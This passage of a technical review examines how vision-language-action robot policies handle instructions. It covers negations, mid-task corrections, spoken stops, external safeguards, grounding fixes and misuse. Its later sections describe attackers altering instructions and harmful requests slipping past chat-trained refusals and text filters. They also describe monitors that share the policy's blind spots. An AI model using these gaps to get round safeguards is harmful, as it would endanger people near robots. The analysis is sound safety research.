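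They then measured how much each layer of the action module contributed to the resulting change in the predicted movement. One can measure this directly by running the network on the altered instruction, restoring one layer's state from the original instruction and seeing how the prediction error changes. Because this is slow, they estimated most effects from gradients and checked selected layers directly.

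In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real one. π0.5 also reacted little to absent objects, less than to changes in the verb. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and, by the gradient estimates, most strongly to reversed directions.

The results are more reliable for GR00T than for π0.5. Gradient estimates correlated strongly with direct measurements for GR00T (0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign.

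A strong reaction to an instruction also doesn't mean that the policy would do the right thing. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they could tell that the word "right" changed the predicted movement, but not whether the arm would have gone right. In Fang and colleagues' real-robot tests, π0.5 usually took the middle cup when asked for the left or right one. No robot moved in Wulff and Cangelosi's study, so they couldn't measure how often a policy asked for an absent object would fetch something else. Results on ICBench suggest that this would happen often, at least when the request otherwise resembles a familiar one.

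### Negated instructions

Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of π0.5's usual instruction. The model completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 episodes (96.7%), compared with 86.7% for the normal instruction. The increase is probably due to chance. But a result this high would be very unlikely if the true rate were 80% or lower, so the prohibition evidently had little effect.

The policy may have chosen the task from the scene alone, without using the sentence, or it may have recognised the task named in the sentence and missed the negation. Robot recordings pair each instruction with a demonstration of the instructed task, so training almost never requires a policy to account for the word "not".

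A test in LIBERO's Goal suite could distinguish a policy that ignores the instruction from one that misses only the negation. Given the instruction "do not put the wine bottle on the cabinet", the first would do whatever it does by default, while the second would put the bottle on the cabinet. The second would be worse in one respect, because forbidding a task would make the robot more likely to do it.

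Negation does change the network's internal states. Grant and colleagues trained simple classifiers on π0.5's internal states to identify the type of prompt, such as negated, empty or naming another object, and these were 99.3% accurate. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the policy uses the information.

### Corrections partway through a task

A person who sees the arm reaching for the wrong can will probably say so while it is moving. Grant and colleagues list mid-episode instruction changes among their test conditions but report no separate result for them.

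A late correction may work less well than a new request at the start. Once the gripper is closing on the soup, the scene suggests the old task more strongly than it did before the arm moved. A correction can also create a situation that the demonstrations don't cover. To switch from soup to tomato sauce, the robot may first have to put the soup down somewhere sensible, but the demonstrations only show people holding the object they wanted. Kim and Park's analysis also suggests that late corrections are less effective, since the instruction mattered mainly at the start of tasks in the Goal suite. However, they replaced the instruction with a blank one, and a new request might have more effect.

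Corrections can also be delayed. If a policy carries out 50 movements at 20 a second before computing the next chunk, a correction can take up to 2.5 seconds to reach the network, and an arm moving at 20 cm a second would travel half a metre in the meantime. With ten movements per chunk, the maximum falls to half a second and 10 cm. Software that discards the rest of the chunk when new text arrives would remove most of the delay, whatever the chunk length.

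A proper test would change the instruction at several points, such as during the reach, just after the grasp and while the arm is carrying the object. It would also record how far the arm moves before changing course, because a response is too late if the arm has already placed the object.

### Not registering a request and not being able to refuse it

When a robot carries out an impossible or forbidden request, the policy may not have detected the problem, or it may have detected the problem but had no way to refuse. The robot's behavior looks the same in both cases, but the two failures need different remedies.

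Most VLAs have no output for refusing a request. The action head always produces some set of movements. The policy could refuse by producing movements close to zero, but it would have to learn when to do that. Demonstrations of successful tasks contain no examples of someone recognizing an impossible request and keeping the arm still.

π0.5 has a partial way around this, because it writes a subtask before it moves. Developers could train it to write that the bowl is missing, and have the software hold the arm still whenever it does. A separate planner can refuse in words already. Its refusal protects only requests that pass through it, though, and the controller underneath will still attempt whatever subtask it receives.

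One way to separate the two failures is to add an explicit "cannot do this" output and train the policy to use it on a few kinds of impossible request, such as those that name the wrong colour. If the policy then also declined requests for absent objects, it had probably represented the problem already and lacked only a way to express it. If it declined only the kinds of request it was trained on, it had probably learned a narrow rule. The driving models that Nguyen and colleagues trained to abstain are encouraging, but they answered questions and did not control an arm.

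Harmful requests raise a further problem because they are often possible to carry out. "Put the knife in the toy box" doesn't contradict a scene with a knife and a toy box, so a policy could detect every contradiction in ICBench and still obey. To refuse, the system has to judge the consequences, which imitating successful demonstrations doesn't teach.

A VLM may have learned to refuse some dangerous requests before robot training. A VLA built on it may no longer refuse them, since robot training can remove most of a VLM's ability to answer even simple questions. A planner that has not gone through that training is a better place to check for dangerous requests. None of the three studies of altered instructions tested harmful requests.

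### Can a spoken "stop" count as a safety measure?

The results for negated and contradictory instructions are a strong reason not to rely on a stop command that works by changing the policy's instruction. "Stop" is also an unusual instruction for a policy that has only received task descriptions. None of the three studies lists a stop command among its prompts, so they give no success rate for one.

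Deleting the instruction does not reliably stop a robot. In tests by Fang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 still completed more than half of their episodes when the instruction was blank. If the microphone fails or the planner returns nothing, the robot may therefore keep moving and act on the scene alone. When the text is missing, the software should stop sending movements to the arm instead of passing the blank instruction to the policy.

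Even a policy that had learned to stop would be hard to certify. If it stops correctly in all of *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 perfect trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 trials without an error, and the result would hold only for the scenes, voices and wordings tested, which might not include a person shouting "no, wait, not that one" in a noisy kitchen.

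Zhang and colleagues write that robots in safety-critical environments must strictly obey the linguistic constraints users give them. That is a sensible goal for a policy, but a safety measure has to work when the policy fails to meet it. IGAR can't be that safety measure because it runs inside the same network and because π0.5 still completed about 90% or more of the contradictory tasks in each suite when using it.

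A spoken stop is more useful if it bypasses the policy. A small program can listen for a few fixed words and halt the arm directly, without waiting for the next action chunk or depending on how the network interprets the word. The program can still fail to recognize a word or detect one that wasn't said, so it is a convenient addition to a physical stop button but can't replace one.

### Safeguards outside the policy

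Other safeguards also work without the policy interpreting anything. Each covers a different part of the problem:

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button wired to the arm's power or brakes | all further movement | harm done before someone presses it |
| Speed and force limits in the arm's own controller | how hard the arm can hit or squeeze | a gentle movement that does the wrong task |
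| Forbidden zones checked against the joint positions | where the arm can go | the wrong object inside the permitted area |
| Separate monitor that can halt the arm | whatever its designers taught it to detect | mistakes it shares with the policy |

The first three can prevent many injuries even if the policy ignores the user's instruction, because they act on the arm's movement. They do little to stop a robot from putting the wrong medicine in someone's cup using safe movements. Preventing that requires a monitor that compares the request with what the arm is about to do.

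A monitor that shares the planner's inputs is not fully independent of it. A second VLM watching the same camera, for example, could be misled by the same sign or be equally uncertain about a blurred image. A monitor that looks for unusual activity inside the policy might miss a swap of "left" and "right". In GR00T N1.7, Wulff and Cangelosi found that reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement but left the overall pattern of internal states almost unchanged. A simpler check could use its own camera and a separately trained recogniser to identify the object nearest the gripper, and halt the arm before the grasp if the object doesn't match the request.

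Developers also have to decide what halting means for each task. An arm above an empty table can usually hold still, but one pouring hot water needs to tilt the kettle back first, and one that has pinned someone's hand needs to release it.

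## How can instructions be tied to the scene?

External safeguards can stop a dangerous movement, but they don't make the robot fetch the right can. For that, developers have to change how the policy combines its instruction with the image. They can intervene while the robot runs, or change the training method or the recordings the policy learns from.

### Enlarging the effect of the instruction

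Fang and colleagues have the policy predict each action chunk twice, with and without the instruction, and then enlarge the difference. They call this Counterfactual Action Guidance:

a = a₀ + ω (a_ℓ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the chunk predicted from the images alone, a_ℓ is the chunk predicted with the instruction, and ω sets the strength. Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy.

Suppose the familiar scene alone would move the gripper 4 cm to the right, towards the soup. A request for the tomato sauce, which stands on the left, reduces that movement to 1 cm. With a guidance strength of ω = 1.5, the movement becomes 4 + 1.5 × (1 − 4) = −0.5, or half a centimetre to the left. With ω = 3, the gripper moves 5 cm to the left. Very strong guidance made the arm handle objects less accurately, and Fang and colleagues settled on 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

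The image-only prediction can come from the same policy with its instruction removed, which needs no training, or from a second policy trained without instructions. The second policy usually worked better. The table shows its effect on LIBERO-CF, the benchmark of counterfactual instructions, in percent of episodes:

| Policy | Touched requested object | With guidance | Completed requested task | With guidance | Completed trained task | With guidance |
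|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 11.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 78.6 | 41.0 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 37.3 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 45.0 | 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 46.3 | 13.2 | 21.7 | 60.9 | 36.2 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 41.0 | 13.8 | 17.1 | 39.3 | 31.1 |

Guidance disrupts the trained behaviour more than it produces the requested one. With guidance, OpenVLA-OFT's completion rate fell 38 points on the trained task but rose only 2 points on the requested task. This is expected when the instruction barely changes the movement, because guidance amplifies the instruction's effect, and an effect near zero stays small when amplified.

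On a real arm, guidance raised π0.5's grounding rate by 9.4 percentage points and its success rate by 17.2 points on average. The guided policy always went for the mustard or the Pringles when asked for that item. But when asked for the left or right cup of three identical ones, it took the middle cup in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 15 without guidance.

Fang and colleagues also compared guidance with extra recordings. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and up to two of each alternative, then requested four alternatives ten times each:

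| Demonstrations of each alternative | Successes in 40 trials | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Two demonstrations per alternative helped more than guidance did, and combining the two worked best. Guidance is therefore most useful for requests that nobody anticipated when recording the data. It adds moderate overhead, since computing a chunk took 133 milliseconds instead of 80 and the second policy nearly doubled the memory needed.

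### When the instruction points to the wrong place

Guidance of this kind assumes that the instruction steers the arm in the right direction, but too weakly. If the policy has an instruction shortcut, the word "soup" also steers the arm towards where the soup stood in training, and strengthening the instruction's effect strengthens that bias too.

Zhang and colleagues described this shortcut in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* and observed it in π0.5. After the soup was moved, the unmodified policy reached it in 21 of 50 episodes. With Counterfactual Action Guidance, the policy reached the soup in only 5, and most of the time the gripper closed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

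Their alternative, Pathway-Separated Guidance, makes separate corrections to the grounding pathway, which runs through the image tokens, and the direct pathway, which bypasses them. Let v be the direction of change that π0.5 predicts at one step of generating a movement. Then v_g is the part of v that disappears when the main camera's image tokens can't read the object names, and v_d is the part that disappears when the movement tokens can't read the instruction. The corrected direction is

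ṽ = v + 5 v_g − v_d

Suppose the soup has been moved to the left from its training position on the right. The grounding pathway contributes −1 (left), the direct pathway contributes +3 (right), and the image alone contributes nothing. If the effects add up, v is +2 and the arm goes right. Multiplying the whole instruction's effect by 1.5 gives +3, which pushes the arm further right. Pathway-Separated Guidance gives 2 − 5 − 3 = −6, so the arm goes left.

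The method needs no training and no information about object locations. Zhang and colleagues compared it on π0.5 with the training-free version of Counterfactual Action Guidance. Each cell gives the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the requested object, followed by the success rate. The LIBERO-CF row leaves out the Long suite.

| Test | π0.5 | Counterfactual Action Guidance | Pathway-Separated Guidance |
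|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects, Object suite | 22.0%, 16.6% | 26.6%, 16.4% | 52.6%, 40.8% |
| Moved objects, three suites | 62.6%, 31.7% | 61.1%, 29.6% | 76.5%, 44.7% |
| Changed requests, three suites | 44.6%, 29.6% | 47.7%, 32.1% | 50.4%, 34.3% |
| LIBERO-CF | 17.7%, 12.3% | 24.7%, 17.9% | 30.9%, 18.2% |

On the original LIBERO tasks, success fell from 96.7% to 95.2% with Pathway-Separated Guidance and to 87.7% with Counterfactual Action Guidance. The larger drop contrasts with Fang and colleagues' report that Counterfactual Action Guidance preserved performance on practised tasks in tests on a real robot with the separately trained policy.

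The researchers chose the strengths 5 and 1 using ten of the 50 starting positions they later tested on, but the gain on moved objects is too large for this tuning to explain. When they moved objects in the Goal suite by more than 30 cm, the policy still completed only 13% of the tasks, though it reached 50% of the objects, up from 24%. Pushing the arm directly towards the object's true position raised the share of objects reached to 81%, so for most objects the correction points the right way but is too weak.

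The method can only amplify grounding that already exists, so it would probably do little for π0, whose attention from an object's name doesn't follow the object when it moves.

### Rewarding movements that reveal the instruction

Guidance leaves the trained network as it is. LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, changes what training rewards. A movement should reveal which instruction the robot received, beyond what the image already reveals:

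score = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

Here ℓ is the instruction, a is the movement, and v is the image. If an observer would guess "soup" with 50% probability from the image and 90% after seeing the movement, the score is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.85 bits. If the image alone makes "soup" 98% likely, no movement can score more than 0.03 bits. The objective therefore can't supply information that the recordings lack.

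The method adds 64 trainable tokens to the VLM and passes only those to the action head. In one training branch, the tokens come before the instruction, so they can draw only on the image. In the other, they come after it and can draw on both. The robot uses only the second branch, so the method adds no computation at run time.

The loss doesn't match the idea behind it. It trains the VLM to predict the instruction from the image and from tokens that have attended only to the image, so those tokens can't hold any information about the instruction that the image doesn't. The loss might train the network to infer the instruction from the image, which is close to the shortcut it is meant to prevent.

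The gains are nevertheless considerable. Average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv, where the extra tokens alone accounted for 2.3 points of the gain, and from 47.8% to 52.6% in RoboCasa. On a real arm, the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, and success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 trials. These tests measure task completion, so some of the improvement may come from better handling of the objects.

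### Making the picture a less reliable clue

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, take a different approach, called task scrubbing. During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the image tokens, and training adjusts the image pathway to make the classifier fail. The total loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w its weight. The classifier learns to reduce L_task, but the researchers reverse the sign of the correction before it reaches the image pathway. The visual clues to the task keep changing, while the instruction stays the same and becomes the easier thing to learn from.

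They trained policies on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. The table gives averages over three training runs:

| Policy | Success, angles swapped | With scrubbing | Did the task matching the angle | With scrubbing | Success, usual angles | With scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 74% |
| π0 | 0% | 48% | 99% | 0% | 70% | 69% |
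| MiniVLA | 0% | 26% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 44% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 28% | 66% | 45% |

Scrubbing removed the shortcut completely in π0 and MiniVLA. SmolVLA didn't follow the camera angle even without scrubbing, but scrubbing still made it far more successful when the angles were swapped. In π0.5, scrubbing failed in one of the three runs, and success with the usual angles fell by 21 points.

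During training on a real two-armed robot, the colour of a cup and a towel in the background revealed the task. Without scrubbing, a SmolVLA variant with an older VLM always followed those cues when they conflicted with the instruction. With scrubbing, it followed the instruction in every trial.

This problem is easier than the one in LIBERO-CF because both tasks had plenty of demonstrations and the misleading cue was irrelevant to carrying them out. On the grocery table, though, the policy needs the same layout that reveals the task to find the soup. The researchers tested only pairs of tasks. They also chose w for each policy partly by its success on the swapped combinations, so a developer using this method would have to know those combinations in advance.

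The researchers also tried penalising attention to the image directly. By their measure, the words came to dominate the policies' internal movement representations, but π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of the swapped episodes. Reducing attention to the image is evidently not enough to make a policy follow its instruction.

Another training remedy is to preserve what the VLM learned before finetuning. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary policy trained to pick up a green mug still reached for it 90% of the time when asked for the pink one. The paper's method penalises the network for drifting from a frozen copy of the VLM. It also trains the network to name the direction of each recorded movement, such as "left" or "up".

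Success rose from 2.3% to 22.6% when objects were swapped, and from 91.1% to 97.0% when instructions were reworded. A policy also trained on general image-and-text data scored zero with swapped objects. Preserving the VLM's knowledge seems to help, but the robot still failed with most of the swapped objects.

### Learning what movement words mean without images

*LA4VLA* removes the image for part of training, so that the policy can't rely on it. It cuts 9,560 recordings from DROID into short segments, uses a VLM to describe each one, and has people check the results. The remaining 33,116 segments average 46 frames and have instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". The policy first learns to predict movements from these instructions and the robot's joint state, and then trains with images as usual.

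The real-robot test suits the question well because each task used the same starting scene for every target. Only the instruction specified which of four buttons to press, which of three shelf positions to put a book in, or which of nine grid cells to put a drink in. Each policy got 20 trials per task.

| First stage of training | Buttons | Book | Drink | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 15% | 40% | 38.3% |
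| Segments with images | 50% | 40% | 55% | 48.3% |
| Segments without images | 85% | 65% | 95% | 81.7% |
| Both kinds mixed | 75% | 85% | 90% | 83.3% |

The second and third rows use the same segments and labels, so the 33-point difference comes from hiding the images. Gains in simulation were much smaller. Average success on LIBERO was already 94.4%, which left little room for improvement, and hiding the images raised it to 95.3%.

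Training without images can teach a policy what "left" or "lift" means as a movement, but not which object is the soup. The instructions in the real-robot tasks mostly specified positions. A test with counterfactual object names would show whether the benefit extends to identifying objects.

### Steering a policy trained on varied wording

Residual Semantic Steering, from *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses a VLM to write many versions of each instruction and trains the policy to produce the same movement for all of them. At run time, it enlarges the difference between predictions with and without the instruction, much as Counterfactual Action Guidance does.

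The study tested rewording in LIBERO's Goal suite, where a policy can't succeed without using its instruction. The reworded instructions added irrelevant remarks, described objects indirectly or mentioned other objects as distractions. Training on varied wording raised π0's average success from 45.1% to 66.8%, and adding the steering lowered it to 65.5%. π0.5 started at 75.6% and reached 78.7% with both. Indirect descriptions remained hard, and both policies still failed about 70% of the time when the instruction called the wine bottle a container for "grape-based drinks".

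With a blank instruction, π0 completed the scene's original task in 25% of episodes without the method and 70% with the full method. With "Do something", the rate rose from 26% to 65%. Zhan and colleagues count these increases as robustness, but a policy that depends more on its instruction should do the usual task less often when nobody has asked for it. The increases also contradict their claim that the method makes a robot hesitate when a request is vague.

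Steering without the varied wording raised the blank-instruction rate to 63%. The formula can't explain this increase either, because the two predictions should be identical when the instruction is blank, and steering should then change nothing. The steered policy probably also differs from the ordinary one in its training.

The method did well in independent tests. Zhang and colleagues found that it reached 78.8% of the moved objects in the Object suite, more than their own method did. It also acted on 58.8% of changed requests, compared with 44.6% for the ordinary π0.5. Varied wording may weaken the link between one exact sentence and one remembered place, but these tests didn't separate the effects of the wording and the steering.

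### Changing the recordings

Recording several tasks in the same scene addresses the cause of the scene shortcut, because the policy can no longer infer the instruction from the image alone. *Language2Drive* (2026), a study of instruction-following in driving, recommends training on several feasible behaviours from matched starting scenes, such as passing a car and following it, with the instruction determining which one to perform. Lian and colleagues likewise call for more ambiguous scenes, which they regard as the fundamental solution.

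Training on new tasks in familiar scenes isn't a quick fix, judging by the experiments of Hou and Zhao. Training π0.5 on a single new task raised success on that task from about 4% to 90%, but the policy could achieve this by memorising the task. Training on 16 new tasks together lowered their average success from 26.2% to 6.2%. Adding the 40 original tasks to the training brought that average back to 27.5%, barely above where it started, and success on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. These were small training runs with scripted demonstrations, so a larger effort might do much better, especially since policies do learn LIBERO's ten Goal tasks in one scene.

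Several tasks per scene don't prevent the instruction shortcut if the objects never move. Recordings can rule out both shortcuts by varying the request and the arrangement independently:

| Request | Soup on the left, sauce on the right | Sauce on the left, soup on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | left | right |
| Sauce | right | left |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither the request nor the arrangement alone predicts where the arm should go, and a policy has to combine them. It could still memorise the four cases, so the objects should be placed in many different positions, some of them far apart.

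Varying the wording during training teaches a policy that "stove" and "cooktop" mean the same thing, but it adds no incentive to use the instruction.

Relabelling old recordings takes less work than making new ones. In *LA4VLA*, for example, pretraining on the relabelled segments with images raised real-robot success by 10 points over no pretraining, though some of that gain could come from the additional training rather than the new labels. *Language2Drive* notes that counterfactual additions to the training data have improved instruction-following in navigation and manipulation. But a new label can only describe something the robot did. If nobody recorded the arm fetching the sauce, relabelling recordings of it fetching the soup won't produce an example.

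### Which failure each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut | Fragility to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Action Guidance | reduces it, most clearly in π0.5 | can make it worse | unknown |
| Pathway-Separated Guidance | reduces it in π0.5 | reduces it in π0.5 | unknown |
| LangForce | probably reduces it | unknown | unknown |
| Task scrubbing | removes it in most tests with two tasks | unknown | unknown |
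| Pretraining without images | probably reduces it | unknown | unknown |
| Residual Semantic Steering | mixed evidence | reduces it in π0.5 | reduces it, mainly in π0 |
| Several tasks per scene | removes its cause | no effect expected | no effect expected |
| Moved objects | little effect expected | removes its cause | no effect expected |
| Varied wording | no effect expected | unclear | reduces it |

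A developer who can still record data should probably do that first, varying requests, positions and wording together. For a π0.5 model that is already trained, Pathway-Separated Guidance has the better evidence of the two training-free methods, because it improved results both when objects were moved and when requests were changed.

Training a policy to follow changed requests better can make it worse at reaching moved objects. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a policy trained with a method called APT reached the right object on 50.1% of changed requests, up from 44.6%. But it reached moved objects only 54.9% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the ordinary π0.5. Developers therefore need to test both abilities.

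### Does closer obedience make misuse easier?

Counterfactual Action Guidance raised π0.5's completion rate on the unfamiliar tasks in LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7%. The formula is the same whether the instruction is to put the soup in a basket or to put a knife in a toy box, so a policy that carries out more requests will presumably carry out more harmful ones too. Guidance would also give an attacker who alters the instruction more tasks to choose from.

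*HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark of safe and hazardous tasks, comes closest to a direct measurement. It found that fine-tuning policies only on safe tasks made them more capable but did not ensure that they avoided hazardous ones. This held across seven kinds of hazard and on a real Franka arm. The danger often comes from the combination of object and target rather than the movement, so a policy can learn a skill from harmless examples and then apply it harmfully. But *HazardArena* did not test the guidance methods, so the size of their effect on misuse is unknown.

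Zhan and colleagues found that moderate steering helped, but very strong steering made the policy much more sensitive to corrupted instructions. They corrupted the instructions at random, and someone who chose the corruptions deliberately could presumably do more harm.

Leaving a policy insensitive to language would be a poor safeguard. A robot with a scene shortcut may fail to carry out a harmful request, but only because it does the familiar task instead. It would also ignore a warning or a correction. If the familiar task becomes dangerous because someone's hand is in the way, the shortcut causes the harm.

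Refusal has to come from somewhere else, and a language model's training to refuse in conversation may not be enough. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested language models on five harmful robot tasks, most of which sounded mundane. Two models that refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text refused in none of 201 trials when they controlled a real robot. A separate filter on the instruction can help, but *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) warns that it can miss requests whose harm is only implied. A filter that reads only the text can't detect whether a doll or a child is next to the bread.

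Avoiding harm and being useful may also need separate training. In exploratory tests, *Language2Drive* found that avoiding a prohibited action and completing a useful replacement were distinct capabilities. A study of any remedy could therefore report, with and without the remedy, how often the policy completes safe new requests, completes harmful ones, stops when told to, and gives in to altered wording. If the policy completes more of both the safe and the harmful requests with the remedy, the developer needs a stronger check on requests before making the policy more obedient.
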